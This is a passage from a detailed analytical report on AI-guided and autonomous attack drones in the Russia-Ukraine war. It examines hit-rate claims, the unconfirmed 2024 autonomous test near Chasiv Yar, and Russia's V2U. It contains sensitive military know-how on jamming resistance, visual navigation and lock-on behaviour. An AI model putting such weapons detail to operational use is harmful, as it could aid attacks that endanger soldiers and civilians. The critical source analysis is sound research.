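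Hunder estimates that Ukraine and Russia each produce several million drones a year. Even if the total were just 2 million, 50,000 modules would equip only one drone in forty. At the end of 2025, the Times reported that drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds.

Use of terminal guidance grew in 2026. Smith's *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (2026) reported in April that another FPV with TFL-1 had received the official approval that allows large state orders. In August an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment said that a considerable share of the country's modern drones could lock on to a target, according to a Business Insider report relayed in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026). By October, according to NPR, dozens of units were flying The Fourth Law's own drone,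 the Lupynis-10-TFL-1. None of these sources gives the share of frontline FPVs that carry terminal guidance, so they don't show whether Azhnyuk's forecast came true.

Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates large-scale use of the technology to 2025 on FPVs and 2026 on fixed-wing drones. He argues that it has "largely solved" the jamming problem that disillusioned Jajcay, the Slovak volunteer. That is probably too strong for FPVs, since jamming can still stop one before the pilot has locked on.

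### What the hit rates count

Azhnyuk told United24 Media that TFL-1 made an ordinary FPV's strikes two to four times more effective for 10% more money. In a post reported by dev.ua, he put the improvement at two to three times for 10% to 20% more, based on what the company was seeing from the field. Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results with FPV drone* reports a company claim of two to five times. None of the three defines effectiveness, which could mean hits per drone launched, targets destroyed or something else, and Defence Matters notes that nobody has published independent test data.

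A fourfold gain in hit rate is possible only for a crew that starts at 25% or lower. Jajcay's team hit its intended target on 43% of sorties, so perfect guidance could have raised its hit rate by a factor of only about 2.3. A novice crew at 10% could in principle reach 40%. The multiplier therefore depends as much on the pilots in the comparison as on the module.

UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports ten hits from ten launches in an early trial of TFL-1. With so few launches, a drone with a true hit rate of 74% would still get ten out of ten in about one of every 20 such trials.

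The army's purchases of TFL-1 do little to confirm the claimed gains in hits, because the module is so cheap that a sensible buyer would order it without believing in a fourfold gain. If it adds 10% to the price of a drone, it pays for itself once it raises the number of hits by more than 10%. If it doubled the number of hits, the low end of Azhnyuk's range, each hit would cost 45% less.

The Bumblebee's figure, an "over 70-percent direct-hit rate via autonomous terminal guidance", comes from its sales pamphlet. The wording suggests that the manufacturer counted only attacks in which the pilot handed over control. If so, the figure excludes every drone that jamming, weather or a mechanical fault stopped earlier. If, for example, 60 of every 100 Bumblebees launched reached lock-on and 70% of those hit, there would be 42 hits per 100 launches, about the same as Jajcay's team managed by hand.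 The 60 is hypothetical, but without the real number nobody can compare the pamphlet's rate with a hit rate for all sorties.

The Bumblebee also went to some of Ukraine's best drone units, which reserved it for important missions. Serhii, a pilot in one of these units, told the Times that he had tested 15 drones with terminal guidance and that the Bumblebee was the best. His comparison deserves some weight, but it doesn't establish a success rate.

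A 2025 CSIS report by Kateryna Bondar compares manual and assisted strikes in general. According to its summary, autonomous navigation, which CSIS takes to include terminal guidance, raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80% and makes a strike "three to four times more likely to succeed". The percentages don't quite match that multiple, because a rise from 20% to 70% is a 3.5-fold increase but a rise from 10% to 80% is eightfold. Later in the report, front-line operators put the success rate at 10–15% for most cheap FPV missions and 30–50% for highly skilled pilots. Compared with the skilled pilots' rate, 70–80% would be 1.4 to 2.7 times higher.

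These percentages come from interviews, not a log of strikes, and success includes landing within the "reasonable radius". In December 2024 Kirichenko reported similar estimates from Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology accelerator. Makarchuk said that most units hit 30–50% of the time and inexperienced pilots as little as 10%, and he projected that AI could raise the rate to around 80%. These numbers are close enough to CSIS's that both may come from the same estimates, in which case part of what CSIS presents as a result was originally a forecast.

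### Doubts and failures at the front

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither army was using AI-guided drones at scale. It cited a Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing drones with machine vision for almost two years. He called the technology "raw" and said it worked "mediocrely" on the small drones used at the front. Guidance usually worked on fixed-wing aircraft, but crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to a target to use it. The drones had trouble homing in on moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres.

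This conflicts with CSIS, which put recognition at an average of 1 km in combat, and with NORDA's 2,000-metre lock that same summer. Differing definitions may explain some of the gap, since a drone might lock on to a dot at 2,000 metres that it could not identify at 500. The products also differ, and a tired crew on a misty morning will not get a company's best range. The manufacturer is the more persuasive source on the general state of the technology in mid-2025, because he was criticising something he had spent two years developing.

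The Institute's technical doubts have held up better than its point about scale. At the end of 2025, officers and technicians who worked with such weapons told the Times that the weapons still tended to be brittle and less accurate than a drone flown by a skilled pilot. People in the industry told Hunder that the software often needed improvement.

The most detailed reports of failure concern the HX-2, a 12 kg winged attack drone with four motors, which the German company Helsing sells as resistant to jamming. It is larger than an FPV and flies further, but it uses the same handover, in which the software proposes a target, the pilot confirms it and the drone completes the attack. *WELT*, Militarnyi's summary of reporting by the German newspaper Die Welt, cites a Ukrainian document according to which the HX-2 hit its target in five of 14 cases (36%). The newspaper attributed the low hit rate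 mainly to unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets and awkward touch controls. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 65%.

Other problems arose before the software had anything to track. Kyiv Post, citing a German defence ministry presentation seen by Bloomberg, reports that only a quarter of the HX-2s in one front-line test launched. Kutielieva and Balachuk (2026), citing Bloomberg's sources, report in *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* that jamming also cut the links to operators. The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues* adds that some of the drones had arrived without the components for terminal guidance and visual target acquisition, which might have made up for the lost links. Because these failures reflect what Helsing delivered,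 they provide hardly any evidence about how well the tracking works.

Helsing rejected the reports. Chomsky, in *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*, quotes the company's statement that the unit involved in recent front-line tests had asked for more than 1,000 additional drones. Helsing also cited hit rates at or near 100% in military trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya. Both sets of figures could be accurate, since nobody in Kenya was adjusting jammers every week to defeat the HX-2.

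A reporter from the German broadcaster DW later watched a crew use an HX-2 near Pokrovsk (*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026). The motor failed to start at the first attempt. The drone took off after that, but clouds moved in, the pilot had difficulty navigating and the crew abandoned the mission. On its next mission, in better weather, the crew hit a truck. The commander said the HX-2 could find targets independently but could not tell whether one had already been destroyed, and that, like most drones, it was vulnerable to electronic warfare. The unit's senior sergeant said that Helsing's earlier model, the HF-1, had also begun badly but, after improvements, now hit more than half its targets in the area.

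### Twenty seconds, or eighty

Locking on from further away protects the attack against a wider belt of jamming, but it also lengthens the time in which the pilot may be unable to change anything. At 25 metres a second (90 km/h), a drone covers 500 metres in 20 seconds and 2,000 metres in 80 seconds. If the target is driving away at 10 metres a second, the drone closes the distance at only 15 metres a second, and both times grow by two thirds.

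| Distance at lock | Time to a parked target | Time to a target driving away at 10 m/s | How far that target drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 20 s | 33 s | 330 m |
| 2,000 m | 80 s | 133 s | 1.3 km |

Someone walking at an ordinary pace covers 28 metres in 20 seconds, enough to come out of a house and reach a truck parked in front of it. In 80 seconds the same person covers 112 metres, and a car at 50 km/h travels more than a kilometre, so a vehicle that the pilot marked on an empty road can be in a village street when the drone arrives. Soldiers may climb out and raise their hands, or medics may reach a vehicle that another drone has just hit. Tracking software of the kind described here tracks the marked object and is not programmed to check who has come near it.

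These times are the longest that a pilot can be without control. If the only jammer is a small one beside the target with a radius of 300 metres, a drone that locks on at 2,000 metres keeps its link for the first 68 seconds, and the pilot can call off the attack during that time if the system allows it. The pilot has no control for the last 12 seconds. Long-range jamming can cut the link immediately after the lock, which leaves the pilot without control for all 80 seconds. If only the command link fails, the pilot may have to watch the hit without being able to prevent it.

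Underdog and the Bumblebee both need a person to mark the target, in line with Ukraine's stated rule that a human must decide whether to strike. But the founder of the Ukrainian company X-Drone told the New York Times that its quadcopters can attack Russian soldiers with or without a human in the loop. He said remote pilots can abort an attack on a target that the software selected, but if communications fail, the drones could find and attack targets on their own. The Times could not establish whether any had done so.

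## The 2024 test near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, told Matthew Sparkes of New Scientist that drones had already hunted and killed people with nobody in control. He said a Ukrainian military unit had tried this about two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, two towns in the Donbas. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a short notice of Sparkes's article, dates the article to 10 June. Kokhanovskyy is the only source for the account. If he is right, this was a fully autonomous attack on people, whereas the UN Panel's evidence on the Kargu-2 could not establish that one had taken place in Libya.

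### Ten quadcopters and a search area

Kokhanovskyy, who founded the esports organisation Natus Vincere before he went into drones, described the test at a Ukrainian embassy press event, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Ten quadcopters took part. dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* reports that they flew 3 to 5 km in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model looked for targets. They sent back no video. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication* adds that operators later flew other drones over the area to check the results and found hits that included "a couple of soldiers and one truck".

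In Kokhanovskyy's test, people chose only a stretch of the front, whereas in the Bumblebee attack at Borysivka two soldiers agreed on a building before the drone dived at it. Craig Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, describes the human decision as "anything the machine identifies inside this box may be attacked". Once the search began, nobody could approve a target, watch a strike or call one off, so the human was out of the loop.

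"Everything" can't be literally true, since the software could attack only what it recognised. In his published remarks, Kokhanovskyy doesn't specify which objects it had been trained to recognise, or what level of confidence it needed before attacking. Smith thinks the hardest technical problem for such a weapon is telling a soldier from a medic, or a military truck from a civilian one. He thinks an empty stretch of front makes this easier, because a commander can assume that anyone moving there is hostile. That assumption helps with civilians, who have mostly left, but not with medics, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender, all of whom are likely to be at the front.

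### Second-hand testimony about an unseen attack

Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that he was not at the test. He attributed it to a military unit that he did not name, and the story came without footage. Niles, in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, reports that Ukrainian military officials did not respond to the magazine's questions about the test. The researcher Gerald Mako writes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't.

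Even the unit could not have watched the attack, because the drones sent no pictures. Its only evidence was the footage that the second group of drones filmed afterwards. Chasiv Yar was one of the most heavily shelled places on the front, so artillery or an ordinary FPV drone could have caused a death or burnt a truck there. To attribute the damage or deaths to the autonomous drones, the unit would have needed pictures of the same ground from shortly before the test, or some recognisable trace of the drones at each hit. Kokhanovskyy may know of such evidence, but he is not reported to have described any.

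The soldiers may not have been the targets, either. If they were in the truck or standing next to it, the software could have selected the truck, and the strike could have killed them too. Kokhanovskyy said that the drones kill everything they see, which suggests that they attacked people directly, but he was describing what the mode was for, and nobody saw what happened in this test.

His numbers are also modest. If "a couple" means two and each drone hit a separate target, three of the ten drones succeeded. The other seven may have crashed, missed, found nothing or hit something that the later flights overlooked. Nobody has said how many soldiers and vehicles were in the area, so it is impossible to tell whether the drones killed "everything" there or only a small part of it.

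Covering 3 to 5 km in ten minutes means an average speed of only 18 to 30 km/h, which is oddly slow. An FPV at 90 km/h would cover 5 km in three minutes and 20 seconds. The quadcopters may have been slow, heavily loaded models, or the ten minutes may have included some of the search. The time may also be a rough figure from someone who heard about the flight later. The low speed doesn't make the test implausible, but it is a reason not to treat the figures as measurements.

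Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the subject. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he is building a 64-drone interception system that needs people only for the last step, and that he wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomous targeting. A story of the technology already working in combat helps him argue for that change. But someone inventing a success would probably have claimed more than two soldiers and a truck, and would not have volunteered that the army never took the idea further.

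Kokhanovskyy's part in the test is less clear. Tom's Hardware calls him a drone maker and technology supplier, and dev.ua identifies him as a co-owner of a company called Aero Center. Niles writes that the drones were "his aircraft" and that his company sent the follow-up drones, which conflicts with Glavnoe's report that a military unit ran the trial. The simplest way to reconcile these accounts is that Kokhanovskyy supplied technology and the unit flew the drones. He could have supplied it before he joined his present company, or separately from it, so that company need not have been involved. Being a supplier would also explain how he heard about a test he didn't attend. His own statement, "We tried it", doesn't clarify his role, because "we" could mean a company, a group of developers or Ukraine.

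The technology for such an attack could plausibly have existed in 2024. Smith argues that Ukraine already had the necessary software and combat footage, so moving to this kind of attack was mainly a decision about doctrine and did not require an engineering breakthrough. Jack, a National Guard programmer, told Euromaidan Press how hard it is to make such systems reliable at scale, but a unit can run a single test with software that fails most of the time if it sends the drones somewhere it is willing to have them fail.

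Several outlets repeated the story in stronger terms. *Line Crossed?* changes "a couple of soldiers" to two dead Russians and says the manufacturer "has confirmed" the killings. dev.ua refers to "several" soldiers. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026) calls the test the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat. All of these accounts rely on the same interview, so they don't corroborate it.

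### Mid-2024, or the counteroffensive of 2023?

Counted back from June 2026, "two years ago" suggests mid-2024, the date Mako also gives. However, Glavnoe places the test "during counteroffensive operations", and Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* places it during "the Ukrainian counteroffensive". Both descriptions are hard to reconcile with a mid-2024 date.

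Russia captured Bakhmut in May 2023. Ukraine's counteroffensive on either side of the city lasted through that summer, and in September its troops retook the villages of Andriivka and Klishchiivka to the south. By mid-2024 the Russians were on the offensive and had reached Chasiv Yar, the next town west of Bakhmut. In early July the Ukrainians withdrew from its easternmost district.

Either the mid-2024 date is right and "counteroffensive" is a loose word for a local counterattack, or the test happened in 2023 and Kokhanovskyy misdated it by nearly a year. The place names fit both dates, because Chasiv Yar was just behind the Ukrainian lines during the fighting for Bakhmut in 2023 and on the front line a year later. Mid-2024 is more likely, because the accounts agree on "two years" and "counteroffensive" is the kind of word that translation or rewriting can introduce. The unit's records could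 settle the question, but nobody has published them.

### Drones that had no link to lose

The drones were supposed to start hunting when they reached the area, whether or not anyone was jamming it, so jamming did not trigger their autonomous mode. According to Kokhanovskyy, there was "no connection to the drone at all". Tom's Hardware also stresses that the mode was switched on deliberately.

Roman Svitan, a military expert and flight instructor, gave Komersant Ukrainian a different explanation. He said "Terminator" is software that activates when the link is lost, not a type of drone. In his version, jamming could trigger the attack, and a drone might switch from pilot to software control during a flight. Kokhanovskyy's version includes no such switch. Komersant Ukrainian does not report that Svitan was involved in the test, so he may have been describing how such software generally works,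 or a later product with the same name. Kokhanovskyy is therefore the better source on the test, even at second hand.

Jamming could still be why someone built the drones this way. The Institute for the Study of War found that Ukraine pursued machine vision partly because so many drones were losing their signal before they reached a target. Svitan also mentioned the radio horizon, the distance beyond which the curve of the Earth blocks the signal, but at 3 to 5 km, hills, buildings and trees would more likely have blocked it. An army might also want autonomy so that it can send ten drones without needing ten pilots.

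The follow-up flights, which returned pictures after the attack, suggest that jamming had not made piloted drones useless in this area. Those drones may have flown higher, where the signal is better, or used other frequencies, and the jamming may have eased by then. Even so, the unit apparently had some way to view the area remotely, and it could have tried to choose targets that way but decided not to for this test.

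Leaving out the link also created a risk of attacking Ukrainian troops, which a piloted drone largely avoids. Svitan said the mode starts far enough from Ukrainian positions to pose no danger to friendly troops, but that is true only if the drone navigates accurately. On a 3 km flight, a 3 km navigation error in the wrong direction could put the search area over the soldiers who launched the drone, and nobody would see the mistake in time to stop it. None of the accounts explains how the drones navigated or what kept them inside the search area.

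### Why it stayed a test

Kokhanovskyy described the mission as a test and said, "We never implemented it more widely." dev.ua reports that he blamed existing restrictions for the lack of progress since then. Ukraine's rules do not allow AI to make the final decision to attack people. He did not say the drones had performed badly. According to Tom's Hardware, other Ukrainian officials at the press event indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

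New Scientist asked academics about the test, among them Mariarosaria Taddeo of the Oxford Internet Institute. Tom's Hardware summarises two responses without naming the academics. One called the news horrendous and said such attacks rob people of their dignity. This objection would apply even if every victim were a lawful target, because it concerns a machine making the decision to kill.

The other academic reasoned that the test must have shown that keeping people in the loop works better militarily, presumably because Ukraine didn't continue with it. Three hits from ten drones would be consistent with that. But Kokhanovskyy said the unit stopped because the government forbade it, so the decision to stop is weak evidence about how well the drones performed.

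The Ukrainians whom Komersant Ukrainian interviewed were much more favourable. Yevgeny Ievlev, a serviceman with the call sign Sheikh, saw the drones as further proof that Ukraine is among the world's leaders in uncrewed technology, which he said had reduced the effect of Russia's larger numbers. Konstantin Kryvolap, an aviation expert, accepted that it would not be sensible to give AI this authority in peacetime, but argued that in war it lets an army strike when jamming hinders the operator. Neither is reported to have known about the test independently. Kryvolap's argument supports terminal guidance equally well, which leaves the choice of target to a person.

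### The Saker Scout and the competing "firsts"

New Scientist had already reported in autumn 2023 that Ukraine was using a quadcopter called the Saker Scout to find and attack targets by itself, and had called this the first confirmed use of a "killer robot", according to The Decoder. The drone's developers at Saker, a company that started out making AI for small businesses, said the same in a Forbes article by David Hambling, published on 17 October 2023 and summarised in Robophilosophy's *Autonomously Attacking Drones*. They said the drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military object, carry 3 kg of explosives up to 12 km and keep working under jamming.

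The Saker Scout existed, and Ukraine's defence ministry had approved it that September. But Shephard Media's *Ukraine approves artificial intelligence-enabled Saker drone for use in combat* shows that the ministry described it mainly as a reconnaissance aircraft that detects targets and passes their coordinates to separate FPVs. DroneXL (2023) also describes it as a scout, with people checking the targets it finds before an FPV team attacks. The approval therefore confirms the recognition software but not the autonomous strikes. The evidence for those strikes is again the word of the drone's makers, who, according to DroneXL, had used the autonomous mode only minimally.

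The reports also differ from Kokhanovskyy's on who or what the drones targeted. The Decoder reports that the Saker Scout attacked only objects such as tanks and caused no confirmed casualties. Some coverage nonetheless argued that its explosions were "almost certainly killing Russian soldiers" without a direct human command. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine deploying attack drones without human oversight?* called this claim somewhat spurious, because a shell also kills people whom the gunner never singled out. The comparison is fair with regard to the deaths but overlooks the choice of target, because a gun crew decides where to aim, while the Saker Scout's software would have decided which tank to hit.

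In March 2024, Pettyjohn wrote in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion* that autonomous swarms "supposedly" hunted for enemies in Ukraine, and contrasted such headlines with more gradual change. A year later, CSIS still called fully autonomous warfare an aspiration. Both judgements concern general practice, so they don't rule out a few autonomous strikes in 2023 or a secret test in 2024.

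If true, the Saker claims could support a claim to the first acknowledged use in Ukraine of drones that selected and attacked military equipment by themselves, but not to the first autonomous killing, since nobody confirmed a death. Kokhanovskyy's account could support a narrower claim, that this was the first time someone from the side that launched such drones said they had killed people. Mako writes that the test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous lethal systems against people. The UN Panel's 2021 passage on Libya, though unclear, makes even that doubtful. In August 2026, The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relayed a New York Times report on a separate "first", a strike in Zaporizhzhia that July.

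Kokhanovskyy left the date of his test vague, so the order of the two Ukrainian claims is uncertain. If the test took place in mid-2024, it came months after the Saker Scout reports, but if it took place during the 2023 counteroffensive, it happened at about the same time as those reports and possibly before them.

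## Russia's V2U drone in the Sumy region, 2025

Ukrainian specialists could take captured examples of Russia's V2U apart, whereas the claims about the Saker Scout and the test near Chasiv Yar came from drone developers. The V2U is a small fixed-wing loitering munition that a crew launches from a catapult. It carries a warhead of about 3 kg. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), Russian cadets showed what appear to be V2Us at a public event in Kazan in September 2024, and the first known combat use followed in February 2025 in Ukraine's Sumy region. On 9 June 2025, GUR, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, published what it had found inside the drones.

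Much of the rest comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist known as "Flash" who examines downed drones and advises the Ukrainian military. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* cites his estimate of 16 May that Russia was flying 30 to 50 V2U sorties a day. That would be 900 to 1,500 a month, two to four times the roughly 400 Lancet launches reported for September 2025. But nine days before his estimate, Euromaidan Press' *New Russian AI drones outsmart Ukraine's electronic warfare* (2025) reported him as saying that the new drone was less widely used than the Lancet. The daily figure may therefore describe only a few busy days.

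### What GUR found inside

In the V2U, GUR found a compact commercial computer able to run image-recognition software, a good camera, a storage drive, a downward-facing laser sensor, a single satellite-navigation module, and a modem for the mobile phone network. GUR thought the drone probably relied on visual navigation.

That is the clearest sign of a design meant to survive jamming, because visual navigation needs no external signal. The laser may provide a second method. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* quotes two analysts from RUSI, a British defence think tank, on how this works in general. A drone flying low and level repeatedly measures its height above the ground to build a profile of the terrain, then looks for the same profile on a stored map. This helps at low altitude, where matching the camera's view with stored pictures can be inaccurate,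 but a flat field offers very little to match.

The satellite module is weaker evidence. NV's *AI-driven drone used by Russia in Sumy poses new threat* (2025) quotes a GUR statement that having only one module "likely indicates Russia’s refusal to use satellite navigation" because of Ukrainian jamming. But a drone that never used satellites wouldn't need even one. Calibre Defence lists satellite navigation as one of the V2U's working options, alongside the camera and a human pilot. The designers may have kept the module for use where the signal gets through, without relying on it.

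The V2U would need a computer for visual navigation alone, so the presence of one doesn't establish whether the drone selects its own targets. GUR stated without qualification that it can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence", though it qualified its findings on navigation with "likely". The published accounts of GUR's examination describe the drone's parts in detail, but not the software's list of targets or any test in which the software chose one.

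A later CSIS study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, reports that the V2U runs a trained neural network that recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity, and it mentions an analysis of recovered software. It also says the network works by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", which is odd, since a network trained to detect objects normally sorts them into classes. The difference matters for civilians because software that reacts to any cluster of moving shapes would treat a market much like a military convoy.

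### The pilot on the phone network

The modem let a person fly the V2U through its camera, like an FPV drone, over a Ukrainian mobile network using a Ukrainian SIM card. This also made the V2U harder to jam than an ordinary FPV, because it could connect to a nearby phone mast however far away its Russian crew was. A jammer would have to overpower the mast's signal, which would also cut off Ukrainian phones in the area.

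The early V2U could therefore deal with jamming in two ways. It could cross a jammed area using its own navigation, then let a person choose the target once the phone connection worked. It could also, if GUR is right, search and attack alone. As with the Kargu-2, a hit looks the same in either case. Mobile-operator records might show whether a particular drone was sending video as it dived, but none of the accounts of V2U strikes cites any.

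Reports from that spring blurred this distinction. In early May, Beskrestnov described the drone as "controlled via LTE mobile networks" (LTE is the 4G phone standard), and also as controlled by artificial intelligence in a way that nobody could jam. Both could be true of different parts of a flight. In June, the Institute for the Study of War still judged that drones with machine vision generally needed some communication with an operator, for example to identify a target.

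The modem may also have helped the Russians train the drone's recognition software. Beskrestnov assumed that they were flying so many sorties partly for this purpose. Calibre Defence pointed out that this would work only if the Russians recovered the drones or got the information back some other way. The modem could have sent pictures back over the phone link. A reconnaissance version that Beskrestnov reported in August could also have brought pictures back, since it lands by parachute after its mission, according to Hubina (2025), in *New AI-powered reconnaissance drone spotted on battlefield*.

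In September, Beskrestnov reported that at least three V2Us had no modem. Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication* reproduces his photograph of the space under the cover where the modem used to be. CSIS similarly reports that drones Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems, but those from October and November had no means of communication. In October, BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* also described a drone Beskrestnov had that neither sent nor received signals, but did not identify it as a V2U.

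The missing modem is better evidence of autonomy than anything in the June findings. Without it, nobody could have guided these drones, approved a target or called off an attack after launch. But a V2U without a link could still fly to fixed coordinates, as Russia's Gerans do, or look for a particular building from a stored photograph. In both cases a person would have chosen the target before launch.

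In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Beskrestnov describes a broader kind of instruction. He says a crew can give an AI-driven drone a picture of what a warehouse looks like and tell it to fly in a certain direction and attack the first one it sees. The crew chooses the class of target and the drone selects the building, so an attack carried out this way with no link would be fully autonomous. Beskrestnov was explaining how such drones work in general, not describing orders recovered from a V2U.

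CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". That is a reasonable judgement for the later V2Us. Their hardware is consistent with autonomy, two sets of Ukrainian examiners attribute target selection to the drone, and removing the modem would make little sense if the drone depended on a pilot. But this is a conclusion about the drone's capability, and the main attempt to show that it has selected targets autonomously in combat relies on the market attacks.

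### The reported attacks on markets

The claim spread in late September 2025 and comes from one sentence by Beskrestnov. While describing the V2Us without modems, he said there had already been cases in which a drone "attacked a crowd of people in a market". Mezha's article gives no date, place or number of casualties.

Other outlets repeated Beskrestnov's remark within days. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, draws on six Ukrainian articles from 23 to 27 September. It restates his remark as attacks on "groups of people, including at markets" and lists death among the types of harm, although he mentioned no deaths. Three of the six headlines name him as the source, so the number of articles provides little corroboration.

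He may have been thinking of Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. On 24 May he had reported seven V2Us there. Long War Journal cites him as saying that the drones apparently detected vehicles near a branch of the delivery company Nova Poshta and people at a nearby market, formed a circle and dived. Long War Journal calls these strikes, but Calibre Defence calls the episode an "attempted strike", and neither reports any deaths or injuries.

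Official reports of other attacks on the village do not fill the gap:

- On 3 May, an attack on the centre injured two women aged 86 and 72 and destroyed a commercial building, according to Petrenko (2025), in *Large-scale fire starts in Kharkiv Oblast due to Russian attack*. The emergency service did not name a V2U.
- At about 4:05 a.m. on 22 May, two drones hit a business and an administrative building without causing casualties. Ukrinform's *Russian Shahed drone attack destroys enterprise and administrative building in Velykyi Burluk* quotes prosecutors' preliminary finding that they were Geran-2s.
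- On the evening of 22 July, drones set fire to about 500 square metres of the market, as Balachuk (2025), in *Russians hit Velykyi Burluk in Kharkiv Oblast with drones*, reports. UNN's *Russian drones attacked a market in Kharkiv region* adds that a post office was damaged and that the one casualty was a woman with an acute stress reaction. Neither identifies the type of drone.

The date, place and casualty count of the July attack on a market are recorded, but no evidence links it to a V2U. Reports of the May episode identify the V2U but give no casualty count. Beskrestnov later said that V2Us had attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026, again without giving a casualty count.

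| Reported attack | Date and place | V2U identified by | Casualties reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles and people near a market | Velykyi Burluk, reported 24 May 2025 | Beskrestnov | No figure |
| Market fire | Velykyi Burluk, 22 July 2025 | Nobody | One acute stress reaction |
| "A crowd of people in a market" | Not given; claim made in September 2025 | Beskrestnov | No figure |
| Petrol stations | Kharkiv, May 2026 | Beskrestnov | No figure |

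CSIS also refers to civilian casualties from the V2U but gives no number. The Insider called the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with experimental AI targeting. If that is right, nobody had documented a civilian death in the earlier V2U attacks, though there may have been some.

Even if seven V2Us did attack the market in May, they may not have selected it autonomously. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in the following two months still carried modems, so Russian pilots could have seen the cars and stalls and picked them as targets. Seven drones would probably have needed several pilots, which is less convenient but still feasible.

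Beskrestnov took the circle as a sign that the drones were acting together, and thought that coloured markings on their wings helped them recognise one another. CSIS considers this plausible but says it cannot confirm it, and GUR did not address the question. A simpler explanation is that the crew had sent all seven to the same point with instructions to circle there, which would look much the same from the ground. CSIS also says the group "deviated from a preplanned mission", but it does not mention anyone having seen the plan, which would be necessary to know this.

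In the Long War Journal, John Hardie suggested two possible explanations for the attack if the drones had found civilian targets by themselves. Their software might be unable to tell civilians from soldiers reliably, or the Russians might have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because Ukrainian troops often use them. The second explanation is more troubling because better recognition would not fix the problem. It also conflicts with Euromaidan Press's description of the V2U as searching for tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences. Calibre Defence found it unclear what the software had been trained to hit. Without that information, an attack on a market could be a recognition error, an order or a pilot's choice.

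### The Lancet and the Shahed with a camera

Russia's earlier step towards onboard targeting was the Lancet, made by ZALA Aero, a company linked to the Kalashnikov group. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* says that Russian claims of AI in the upgraded Lancet-3 in 2023 had no real confirmation beyond promotional videos and Russian media. Later evidence is somewhat better. CSIS cites a Lancet operator who said he could switch on a feature called "Ira" near the target, which "takes over and does the job". Usually, a reconnaissance drone first finds the target, and the ground station selects it and sends the Lancet its coordinates and picture. Russia has also put such terminal guidance on its much cheaper Molniya drones. ZALA has also credited Lancets with hits on fast Ukrainian sea drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that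 the final approach looked more as if a person were flying.

The MS001 is a version of the Shahed, which Russia calls the Geran. Ukrainian forces shot one down in the Sumy region in June 2025. Oleniak (2025), in *Ukraine's intelligence reveals stuffing of modernized Russian Shahed with camera and AI*, reports that GUR found an infrared camera and a computer for analysing video. A Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, made the boldest claims about the drone in a LinkedIn post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. He wrote that it "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands" and picks the most valuable target. He also listed a radio modem and an antenna that protects satellite navigation from false signals, so the drone was still designed to use outside signals. Frontliner says the Shahed confirmed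 in combat that month had radio control, which would have allowed a person to intervene. More than a year later, Beskrestnov told an interviewer it was only "a question of time" before Shaheds used neural networks to identify targets, which is hard to reconcile with Klochkov's description.

Russian developers have made a narrower claim for their own technology. In September 2025, Defense Mirror's *Russia Develops AI Target-Locking Drone Tech Resistant to Electronic Warfare* (2025) reported that a Moscow group had introduced a system that lets drones operate without human control "once a target is identified" and stay on course under jamming. The group said it was already using the technology in the war. The system described locks onto a target, as the Lancet does, and the report does not mention the V2U. When GUR published its findings, it was still unclear which company had developed the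 V2U, so the findings could not be compared with a manufacturer's advertising or denial, whereas the UN Panel's account of the Kargu-2 could.

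## Ukrainian strikes behind the front: the June 2025 airfield raid and the Hornet

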